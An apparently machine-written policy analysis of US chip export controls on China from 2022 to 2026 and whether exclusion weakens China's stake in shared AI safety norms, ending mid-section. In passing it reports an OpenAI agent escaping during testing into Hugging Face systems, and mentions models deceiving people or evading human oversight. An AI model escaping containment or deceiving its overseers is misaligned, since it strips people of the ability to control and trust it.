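# Exclusion from AI compute and China's participation in shared AI safety norms

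## US chip controls on China and the safety norms at issue

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Over roughly the same period, governments and AI companies have begun to agree on ways to limit the most serious risks from those models. China takes part in only some of that work, and in July 2026 it founded its own body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

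One Chinese argument is that a country shut out of a technology has less reason to uphold safety rules led by the countries that excluded it. This is plausible but not obviously right. States have previously been excluded from nuclear and missile technology, replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals, and space stations. Some later joined the relevant rules, some stayed out, and some followed the rules without joining. For AI, much depends on what the United States withholds, what it would accept in exchange, and which safety norms are in question.

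### Compute, and why a government can control it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models (running a trained model is called inference). Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips, which data centres link together by the thousand.

Chips are the easiest input to AI development for a government to control, because someone has to manufacture, ship and install them, whereas an algorithm can be emailed across a border. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia and its American rivals AMD and Intel design the main AI chips, factories in Taiwan produce the most advanced ones, and those factories depend on equipment from a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. A government with legal power over a few of these companies can therefore restrict supply to everyone who buys from them.

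People worried about AI safety developed much of this reasoning before it became China policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay sharply critical of the controls, traces the idea to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. It then describes a shift around 2021 and 2022 from preventing misuse in general to slowing China.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to two weaknesses in the US controls. Smuggling is widespread, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built strong models on limited hardware by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. The commentary accepts that the controls still limit how much compute Chinese companies have. Exclusion in this case means that China can still get chips, but they are scarce and expensive.

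### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods whose export it restricts. Each entry gives a technical description and the destinations to which it applies. If a chip meets the description and the buyer is in one of those destinations, the exporter has to apply for a licence.

The outcome of an application then depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under "case-by-case" review, they start with no presumption either way. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list.

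The Bureau also controls goods made outside the United States with American technology or software, under the foreign direct product rule. This lets an American regulation bind a factory in Taiwan. The Bureau's Entity List names organisations that need licences even for goods that others can buy freely.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The first package of US chip controls came on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export high-performance AI chips, and computers containing them, to China, with a presumption of denial for most licence applications. The package also targeted China's ability to make such chips itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the thresholds for Chinese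 factories, which include making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to help such a factory. The US imposed the chip control unilaterally, without the agreement of any international export regime.

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued two rules that it said reinforced the first package. The rules changed the performance thresholds at which a chip needs a licence. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market to fit within the limits.

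In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment and foreign-made goods. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the package also extended controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. The government also added many more Chinese companies in the chip supply chain to the Entity List.

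In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of the H20, which Chinese companies wanted mainly for inference. In July it reversed itself and said it would license the chip, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December 2025 President Trump cleared the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, for sale to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue.

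In a rule published on 15 January 2026, the Bureau replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings (Federal Register, 2026). One ceiling is on memory bandwidth and the other is on "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The H200 is below both. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

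The Bureau's latest filing, on 16 November 2026, tightened the controls again. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Until then, Chinese companies could rent American chips in foreign data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that members of Congress regarded this as a loophole, and that US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

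The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. A data centre already serving such customers has 90 days to obtain a licence. The government exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" compute at 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across linked sites. The January ceiling was 21,000 points per chip, so a small cluster of about 570 chips at that ceiling would reach the threshold.

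The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there. It also leaves Chinese chip designers fewer ways to have advanced processors made at foreign factories. Officials will review applications for remote access case by case, so the rule does not ban it outright.

### China's own limits on buying chips

Since the H200 decision, China has limited purchases of that chip more tightly than the United States has. Washington licensed about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) puts the American allowance at up to 75,000 chips per company, while *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Financial Times figure of up to 100,000. The total allowance would therefore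 be roughly 750,000 to one million chips. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve every purchase. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, cites an earlier report that Chinese approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

Actual deliveries fell well short even of that. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent were found to have received about 10,000 chips each. According to Stan, Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips in mid-September. That is a fair description of bulk shipments, but some chips had already got through. By early November about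 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

Beijing has refused chips that its own companies are asking for, which AsiaOne attributes to reluctance to depend further on American technology. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, but preferred that they use Chinese processors for inference. Beijing also wanted buyers to keep most of the chips they were allowed in Hong Kong, which, as Tom's Hardware notes, lacks the electricity to run them. The companies clearly want more. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year before.

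China has therefore chosen part of its exclusion, and any argument that blames American denial for China's conduct has to leave that part out. It is hard to say how large that part is, because China has turned down a chip that is a generation old but has not been offered Blackwell or the best chipmaking equipment. The controls may also have caused the refusal. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and permitted it again in July, which would give Chinese planners good reason not to build an industry on the next offer. This is an inference about motive, but it fits the concern about dependence that Reuters reports.

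### Washington's stated reasons

The United States first justified its chip controls on military grounds, and it still does. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems, and design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. It also cited a human-rights concern, the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The November 2026 rule again cites weapons of mass destruction, along with cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

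The competitive reasons for the controls have become more explicit over time. Squire Patton Boggs read the December 2024 package as aiming to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, both of which the Bureau treated as national security matters. The H200 rule in the Federal Register goes further and cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Several of its conditions protect American customers. Exports must not delay US orders, and shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to US users.

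These texts contain little about AI safety in the sense of keeping any developer's models from causing catastrophe. The Bureau's concerns partly overlap with AI safety, since both cover a model that helps its user build a biological weapon. But the Bureau is concerned with China's use of capable models and its remedy is to limit China's compute, whereas a safety norm would also apply to American models.

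This evidence is limited because the statute behind the controls authorises them on grounds of national security and foreign policy, so officials would have written their reasons in those terms even if they had other motives. The safety case did have supporters outside government. Anthropic, an AI company that presents safety as its founding purpose, urged the US government in March 2025 both to test models more rigorously and to keep strict chip controls on China, as The Cairo Review recounts. This shows that some advocates had safety motives, but not that the government offered China any bargain about safety.

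### Four kinds of shared safety norm

A shared AI safety norm is a rule, commitment or working practice that rival states both accept for limiting serious AI risks. It need not be legally binding. Existing and proposed norms fall into four kinds.

Declarations are statements of shared concern by governments. In the standard example, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China and more than two dozen other signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

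Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or deploying a model.

Specialists already test AI models jointly. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. A network of these institutes grew out of the Bletchley meeting. The Cairo Review describes their work with leading developers on ways to check whether a model could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

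Incident notification would oblige one state to tell another when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The closest thing the US and China have is an agreement from the 2026 summits to improve communication about AI risks, which falls well short of a duty to report incidents. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) mentions the agreement among the results of the leaders' earlier meetings.

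These kinds of norms require very different things of a participant. Signing a declaration requires almost nothing of a government, so losing access to chips is unlikely to affect whether it signs. Joint testing can mean letting foreigners learn what a country's best models can do, and notification means admitting failure to a rival. If resentment over chips keeps China out of anything, it is more likely to be joint testing or notification.

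### Conditional and unconditional denial

A state can withhold a technology conditionally or unconditionally. In conditional denial, it offers to release the technology if the other state accepts stated rules, which gives the excluded state a reason to accept them. In unconditional denial, it makes no such offer, so accepting rules would not restore the excluded state's access.

None of the published terms of the US chip controls offers China chips in return for accepting an AI safety norm.

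The US has attached many other conditions to chip sales. To get an H200 licence, an exporter must show that the sale is not for a prohibited military use, that the buyer will keep unauthorised users off the chips, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the hardware. The laboratory checks that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims, but does not assess models later trained on them. These requirements apply to companies. The US government also took its 25% cut, and it approved the sales after trade negotiations. When Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026, the US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up, according to Stan.

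One early condition did address the Chinese government directly. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that if a government kept American inspectors from checking how a company used its imports, the company would go onto a list of unverified buyers after 60 days and could move to the much stricter Entity List after another 60. So Beijing could protect individual companies by admitting inspectors. But the rule concerned how American goods were used, and complying with it would not have lifted the chip controls.

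Of the US chip controls, the AI Diffusion Rule came closest to setting a safety condition. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to govern chip exports worldwide. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule promised advanced chips and models to destinations and organisations willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". This made access conditional, but The Cairo Review describes the rule's purpose as preventing Chinese companies and researchers from accessing restricted hardware anywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

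## The Chinese argument that chip denial weakens China's stake in safety norms

Chinese officials often object to technology restrictions and call for international rules on AI risk, but they rarely say that the restrictions make China less willing to accept such rules. A few Chinese scholars say something close to this, and foreign commentators often attribute the view to Beijing. Distinguishing these sources matters because officials can complain about unfair treatment without claiming that it will change what China does.

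### What Chinese officials have said

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is still the basic statement of China's position. The ministry holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It also asks for safety tests graded by risk, for AI that stays under human control, and for talks at the United Nations (UN) on an international institution. It makes none of these requests conditional on access to technology.

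International Business Times reported the initiative together with the second round of US chip controls, which Washington had announced a day earlier. A foreign ministry is unlikely to draft such a document overnight, and the first round of controls was already a year old, so the timing is weak evidence that the initiative was a reply to the second round.

The clearest official statement of a causal link came in July 2024 from Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, who said that American measures would "divide the world" in the standards and rules governing AI. China Daily (2024) presented the remark alongside an account of the chip controls, but according to Fortune (2024), Fu was criticising a proposed US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The same reasoning applies readily to chip controls. Fu predicted that the world's rules would split but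 did not say that China would stay out of a particular set, and he also said China looked forward to more cooperation with the United States on AI.

Premier Li Qiang addressed chips more directly in July 2025, in the Shanghai speech that proposed WAICO. TechCentral reported his warning that monopoly, controls and restrictions would turn AI into an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Li listed a short supply of AI chips among the challenges but did not name the United States, according to Deccan Herald's *China's Premier Li proposes global Artificial Intelligence cooperation organisation* (2025). He also discussed security risks. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) contrasts this with President Trump's plans, announced days earlier, to cut AI regulation. Li did not explicitly connect the chip shortage to the proposed institution.

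*More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), the white paper that China's State Council Information Office published in June 2026, has the harshest language. In it, the Office accuses unnamed countries of building "small yards with high walls" and "parallel systems", and of stretching the idea of national security to hold back other countries' technology. It also says the existing system of global governance needs reform, not wholesale replacement. At the launch, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all parties to join WAICO (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026).

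A month later Xi (2026), in *Full text*, asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. PBS took this as a rebuke to the United States for restricting technology sharing, which is the natural reading. But Xi never mentioned chips, and mentioned the United States only as the place where researchers first proposed the idea of AI. One of the speech's four main points was about keeping AI secure and under human control.

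None of these texts contains a threat to stay away from safety norms. That is only weak evidence about what Chinese leaders think in private, because they are presenting China to developing countries as the open and cooperative AI power, and a threat to withhold safety cooperation would undermine that image.

### Scholars and commentators who make the link

Among named Chinese scholars, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has tied restrictions to safety talks most directly. In April, Xiao (2026) warned in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that security narratives could become "tools of exclusion" and split the world into competing technology blocs. In May, Xiao (2026) argued in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that treating every AI advance as one side's loss makes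 safety cooperation politically difficult just when both countries need it most.

The most specific version of this argument came in September, in Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao wrote that the obstacles to official talks are more political than technical, and that progress needs a minimum of mutual confidence. One way to build that confidence, Xiao suggested, would be to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The request was modest, since it concerned only the timing of new controls and did not ask Washington to lift existing ones. Washington's November rule on rented chips nevertheless took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit.

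*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of each side's sincerity in AI talks. The centre sees China as willing to discuss AI safety but unlikely to accept case-by-case American approvals as a substitute for fair market access. It suggests that Beijing could see paying Washington a share of the revenue and submitting to American testing as recognising US authority over the supply chain.

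Foreign commentators have asserted this link more strongly. The Cairo Review argues that US policy has blocked an international safety regime, because no guardrails can be globally acceptable without China. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Fortune (2026) that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led framework for AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, describes WAICO as both a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI products. These are outsiders' interpretations of Beijing's motives, and Schaefer's would make sense even if China could buy every chip it wanted.

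### How denial is supposed to reduce participation

The argument joins four claims together. Each could be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that denying China chips removes the benefits of joining a safety body. Showing this would require a safety body that gave its members chips, models or testing tools and withheld them from China. The chip controls are poor evidence for the claim because Washington has never offered China chips in exchange for accepting a safety norm, so the controls did not take away a benefit of accepting one.

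A looser version of the argument is more plausible. Methods for testing the most capable models are more useful to countries that can build such models, so a country short of compute gains less from joint testing. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group describes a similar pattern in the DigiChina forum. She says decision-makers in Beijing treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and official rhetoric changed as the models approached the frontier. On this account, the controls reduce China's interest in safety only to the extent that they keep Chinese models behind, and they have not kept them very far behind. Fudan University cites a Stanford finding that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences.

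Proponents of the argument also claim that chip denial makes safety talk look like containment. Good evidence for this would be a Chinese agency or company rejecting a specific safety proposal and citing the controls as its reason, or Chinese participation falling after each tightening and recovering after each relaxation. The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* recounts complaints by the writer Zilan Qian about American researchers who showed their export-control work to Chinese nationals or assumed that Chinese nationals would support it. Qian concludes that calling the controls "AI safety" damages the cause of AI safety in China.

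The suspicion has some basis. On 14 May 2026, in the middle of the Beijing summit, Anthropic called for tighter limits on Chinese access to compute. Silicon Ranch replies that the organisations working on chip controls are usually not the ones engaging with China on safety. The research institute RAND works on controls, for instance, while METR, which tests AI models, and the safety group Concordia lead engagement with China. Chinese counterparts may trust the organisations that engage with them without trusting those that work on controls. The US government has also defended the controls mainly on military grounds, so the controls' supporters have mixed containment with safety more than the regulations have.

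A further claim is that chip denial lets the countries that hold the chips set the rules. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this some support in May 2026 when, according to Fudan University, he said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then roll them out to the world. China's State Council Information Office maintains that rules win wide recognition only when all countries take part equally in making them. Proving the claim for AI would require showing that China was absent or overruled when a norm was drafted, that it rejected the norm for that reason, and that a shortage of chips contributed to its weak position. The last part is the hardest to show because a country's role in drafting norms does not necessarily depend on how many chips it has.

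Finally, proponents of the argument say that chip denial makes separate institutions more valuable. Supporting this claim would require evidence that China founded WAICO because of the controls and uses it in place of other bodies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This suggests that WAICO came from a plan pursued over several years, but the plan appeared after the first controls, so they may still have prompted it. Founding WAICO also does not prevent China from joining other bodies. It would reduce China's participation elsewhere only if it took up the diplomatic effort or gave Beijing a respectable reason to refuse.

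### A simple model of joining

The argument is easier to test as a comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a state joins a safety norm if

B + V − C > O

Here B is the value of benefits tied to membership, such as technology, money or a say in the rules. V is how much the state reduces its own risk by joining. C is the burden of the constraints it accepts. O is its outside option, the best it can do without joining.

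V measures only the extra protection a state gains by joining the norm, not how much it fears AI accidents. If other countries will follow the norm anyway, a state that stays out still gets much of the safety benefit.

The numbers in this table are invented and serve only to show how the parts interact.

| Case | B | V | C | O | B + V − C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Joins |
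| Denial cuts the benefits | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stays out |
| Same denial, larger safety gain | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Joins anyway |
| Access offered on condition of joining | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Joins |

The first two rows illustrate the Chinese argument that the state fears accidents as much as before, but joining is no longer worthwhile. In the third row, the state loses the same benefits but still joins.

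With C at 5 and O at 1, the state joins when B and V together exceed 6. Denial lowers B from 3 to 1, so V must then exceed 5 rather than 3 for the state to join. Denial therefore changes the decision only if V is more than 3 and no more than 5. If V is lower, the state stays out even without denial, and if V is higher, it joins despite denial. If V is above 6, the state would join even if membership brought no other benefit.

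So the argument works only if V is small relative to B, meaning that the safety gain alone would not justify joining and the state's choice depends on the benefits of membership. Whether that is true of China depends heavily on the norm. China is one of the two leading AI powers, so a norm that binds both could reduce its risks a great deal, while one that leaves American developers unconstrained would offer it much less. C also varies with the norm. If it falls from 5 to 1 in the second row, as it might for a mere declaration, the state joins despite the denial.

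In the model, suspicion of containment would raise C, because a rule designed to slow a country down harms it more than one designed to prevent accidents. Rules written by others would also raise C, or lower B if a say in the drafting is one of the benefits. A rival institution would raise O. In the first row, adding one point to either C or O keeps the state out. A past refusal therefore doesn't show by itself whether the cause was lost benefits, suspicion or a better alternative.

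The fourth row assumes that the state believes the offer. If the state is unsure that the promised technology will arrive, B is 6 multiplied by the chance it assigns to delivery, and in this example it joins only if that chance is above one in three. After Washington's reversals over the H20, China has reason to be sceptical. The terms of an offer can also raise C while the chips raise B, if Beijing sees American testing and revenue-sharing as submission to US authority, as Fudan University suggests.

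### China's own reasons to fear accidents

The most obvious objection is that China does not need chips to care about safety. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, before the chip controls. That interest grew into CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In his Shanghai speech, Xi Jinping called for measures against "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the DigiChina forum that this was Xi's first known mention of that risk in AI specifically.

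China also regulates its own models. According to *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026), a company must register a generative AI service, with a security self-assessment of more than 100 pages, before offering it to the Chinese public. By the end of 2025, 748 services had been registered.

This is strong evidence that China would take some safety measures whatever the United States did about chips, but weaker evidence that it would join shared norms, because a government can regulate its own companies without letting foreigners test their models. Much of the registration process concerns what models may say, and Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. In the model, fear of accidents raises V only when joining reduces the danger more than acting alone would.

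Xiao mentions an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and engineers contained it with help from a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. Xiao takes this as a sign of how much international cooperation matters. But the engineers didn't need an agreement between governments, because the Chinese model was open-source and anyone could use it.

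### The claim as a bargaining move

A government that wants chips benefits from saying that denying them endangers safety cooperation, whether or not that is true. Domino Theory reports that Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees America's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap in AI. The Fudan centre's description of chips as a test of sincerity fits that strategy.

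China's argument could be both useful in bargaining and true. Beijing has been turning away H200s that Washington is willing to sell, which is a reason to doubt that China is using safety talks mainly to obtain chips. If it were, it would presumably take the chips on offer, although it may be holding out for better ones or for access that Washington cannot revoke.

The same behaviour is a problem for the Chinese argument, because the less China wants American chips, the less it can lose by being denied them. Supporters of the argument can still say that the damage comes from the hostility the controls express. This reply is fair, but it gives up the claim about lost benefits and rests the case on China's suspicion of the United States. It also implies that selling China a few more chips would not do much good.

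Suspicion did not stop Chinese and American experts from meeting. Xiao reports that they kept holding unofficial "Track II" talks on loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks through the years of chip controls. But these talks commit nobody to anything, so they are weak evidence of whether suspicion would stop a binding agreement.

### Chinese-led bodies in other fields

WAICO might well have appeared without any chip controls, because China also founds international organisations in dispute settlement and development finance, where nobody is denying it a technology. It began creating the International Organization for Mediation in 2022. In May 2025, 33 countries signed the founding convention in Hong Kong, and the organisation opened that October. In 2015 China set up the New Development Bank with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. By March 2026 the bank had approved $42.9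 billion in loans for 139 projects, according to China's State Council Information Office.

The best reply is that China is also excluded in these fields, but from decisions rather than from technology. In the same white paper, the government complains that other countries have held up changes to voting shares at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, leaving developing countries with too little voice. On that view, China builds new institutions where it lacks influence over the old ones. Exclusion would still be a cause of new institutions, as the argument claims, but chips would be a secondary grievance. Relaxing the controls would not by itself bring China into bodies where it still had little say.

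New organisations also do not necessarily replace old ones. China's State Council Information Office writes that China belongs to nearly every universal intergovernmental organisation, and presents the mediation body as a complement to existing courts and arbitration. Founding a parallel institution is evidence of withdrawal only if China then participates less in other institutions.

### Denial as leverage

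Some American officials and analysts believe the opposite, that denying China chips makes it more willing to accept shared safety norms. They reason that if China is losing the race, an agreement that restrains both sides looks better to it than continuing alone. Domino Theory quotes Bessent as doubting that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead. McGuire would pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls, so that the United States can settle on its own rules first and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic adds that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products before making them safe, and both governments will hesitate to regulate.

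In the model, leverage of this kind lowers O. In the second row, denial has cut B to 1, and B + V − C is 0. If staying out means losing a race, O might be −1, so the state joins. Denial can therefore raise O by making separate institutions more attractive and lower it by making separate development less attractive. Determining which effect is larger requires evidence as well as theory.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group objects that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. The controls themselves include no promise of relief, which leaves a gap in the argument that they provide leverage. A lead in chips might bring China into negotiations, but pressure gives a state a reason to accept a rule only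 if accepting it brings relief.

Chatham House argues that the US lead is shrinking because of smuggling, more efficient models and the fact that national advantage depends increasingly on how quickly a country puts AI to use. Smaller models that do not need the best chips are good enough for many of those uses. Chatham House recommends further controls on large training runs, on who may query advanced models and on who may reach them through the cloud. If it is right about the trend, a government that intends to trade chip access for safety commitments should do so soon.

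Silicon Ranch, which supports export controls, suggests selling China no chips but letting Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, with monitoring for dangerous uses. This access would keep its value as leverage because it is easier to withdraw than a chip already in China. Washington has since required licences for such rentals, though a licence could in principle carry a safety condition.

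The controls also affect Chinese companies, some of which could join safety commitments themselves. Sun describes a loop in which controls make foreign chips scarce, so companies depend more on domestic computing, which local governments subsidise. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone, for example, refunds 40% of computing costs on Chinese chips and 30% on others. Dependence on subsidies gives companies a reason to follow the state's priorities. They also look for other ways to make their models more capable, including training them on the outputs of American models, which provokes calls for tighter controls.

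Sun writes about industrial incentives, not diplomacy, and the link from subsidies to political alignment rests largely on Sun's own theory of how Chinese companies behave. Sun also accepts that the loop would break if domestic chips became too weak to train competitive models. Still, the more Chinese companies depend on the state for compute, the less independently they can join safety norms. Zhipu AI was able to sign the Western-led Seoul commitments in 2024 without its government having to join anything. Greater dependence would mean Beijing could make companies comply with a norm it adopted, but it would also make it harder for them to sign one that Beijing had decided against.

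### Four predictions

A state denied chips will stay out of shared safety norms if the lost benefits and its resentment outweigh the gain in safety. In that case, its officials would likely cite the denial when they refuse particular rules, and refuse most often where a norm requires the most trust, such as joint testing. Restoring access would then likely lead the state to join. If it still stays out, the denial was probably not the reason.

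If a state instead joins later, the best clue to the cause is what changed shortly before. An offer of technology or money suggests B, and a serious accident suggests V. The cause is harder to identify if the state has already built the technology itself, because this makes it less dependent on the members but also gives it more to protect and a stronger claim to help write the rules.

A state can also follow the rules without joining. This is likely when it can get most of what it wants by behaving as the members do, and when membership is either closed to it or politically damaging. Safety may then improve nearly as much as if it had joined. But an outsider can interpret the rules for itself, and the members have no right to inspect it.

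Lastly, denial may make no difference. If so, the state would join or refuse shared norms at about the same rate with or without access, and would found rival bodies just as readily in fields where nobody had excluded it.

Comparing excluded states with included ones is a poor way to choose between these predictions, because governments mostly deny technology to rivals, who would cooperate less anyway. More useful evidence comes from periods when a state's access changed while the rivalry continued, or from cases where a state faced the same rival in two fields and was shut out of only one.

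## China in AI safety summits, safety institutes and UN bodies, 2023–2026

China's access to American chips changed several times between 2022 and 2026, while its rivalry with the United States continued. Governments held AI summits throughout those years, and China signed the summit texts every time. If losing chips made China less willing to accept shared norms, it should have signed fewer of them soon after the controls tightened. However, there were few summits, and most of the texts required very little.

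### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks after Washington tightened its chip controls. Inviting China was controversial, but according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), the British government thought China's presence was critical. China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union, but it also used the summit to complain about access. Its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the meeting that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI", BusinessCloud reported. Beijing had made the same demand in its Global AI Governance Initiative a fortnight earlier.

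*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) committed its signatories to little. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern and to build their own policies in response, which could differ with national circumstances. They also promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on the safety of the most capable models.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, had a leaders' session and a ministers' meeting. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as Britain had done at Bletchley. The leaders' session produced a declaration and a plan for safety institutes to cooperate. China attended the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign its statement.

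That statement was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that ministers agreed to work together on testing guidelines and on thresholds for "severe risk", such as a model finding ways to evade human oversight. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of 27 countries in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Neither was a target of US chip controls at the time, so a missing signature may be unrelated to chips. China's missing signature is more informative than theirs because The Independent reports that China took part in the talks. It may have disliked the content, its place in the lower tier, or the chip controls.

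Lower-tier status is the weakest of these explanations, since China had the same status at Bletchley and signed. The chip controls had also changed little between the two summits, and the biggest change was in the text.

Washington tightened its controls twice more before the Paris summit in February 2025. China still signed the summit's declaration on safe, open and inclusive AI, which had 61 signatories according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

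India formally invited China to the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025) described the invitation as a sign of easing relations between the two countries. China again sent a vice minister of science and technology, this time Chen Jiachang. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG, 2026) reports that one of its scholars helped prepare the summit's final documents and another attended an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety.

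Both China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). By then safety was no longer the summits' main subject. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists the declaration's seven pillars, which include human capital, wider access to AI, and trustworthy and energy-efficient systems. Endorsing the declaration did not commit the 89 countries and the EU to any limit on their models.

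### The military AI summits

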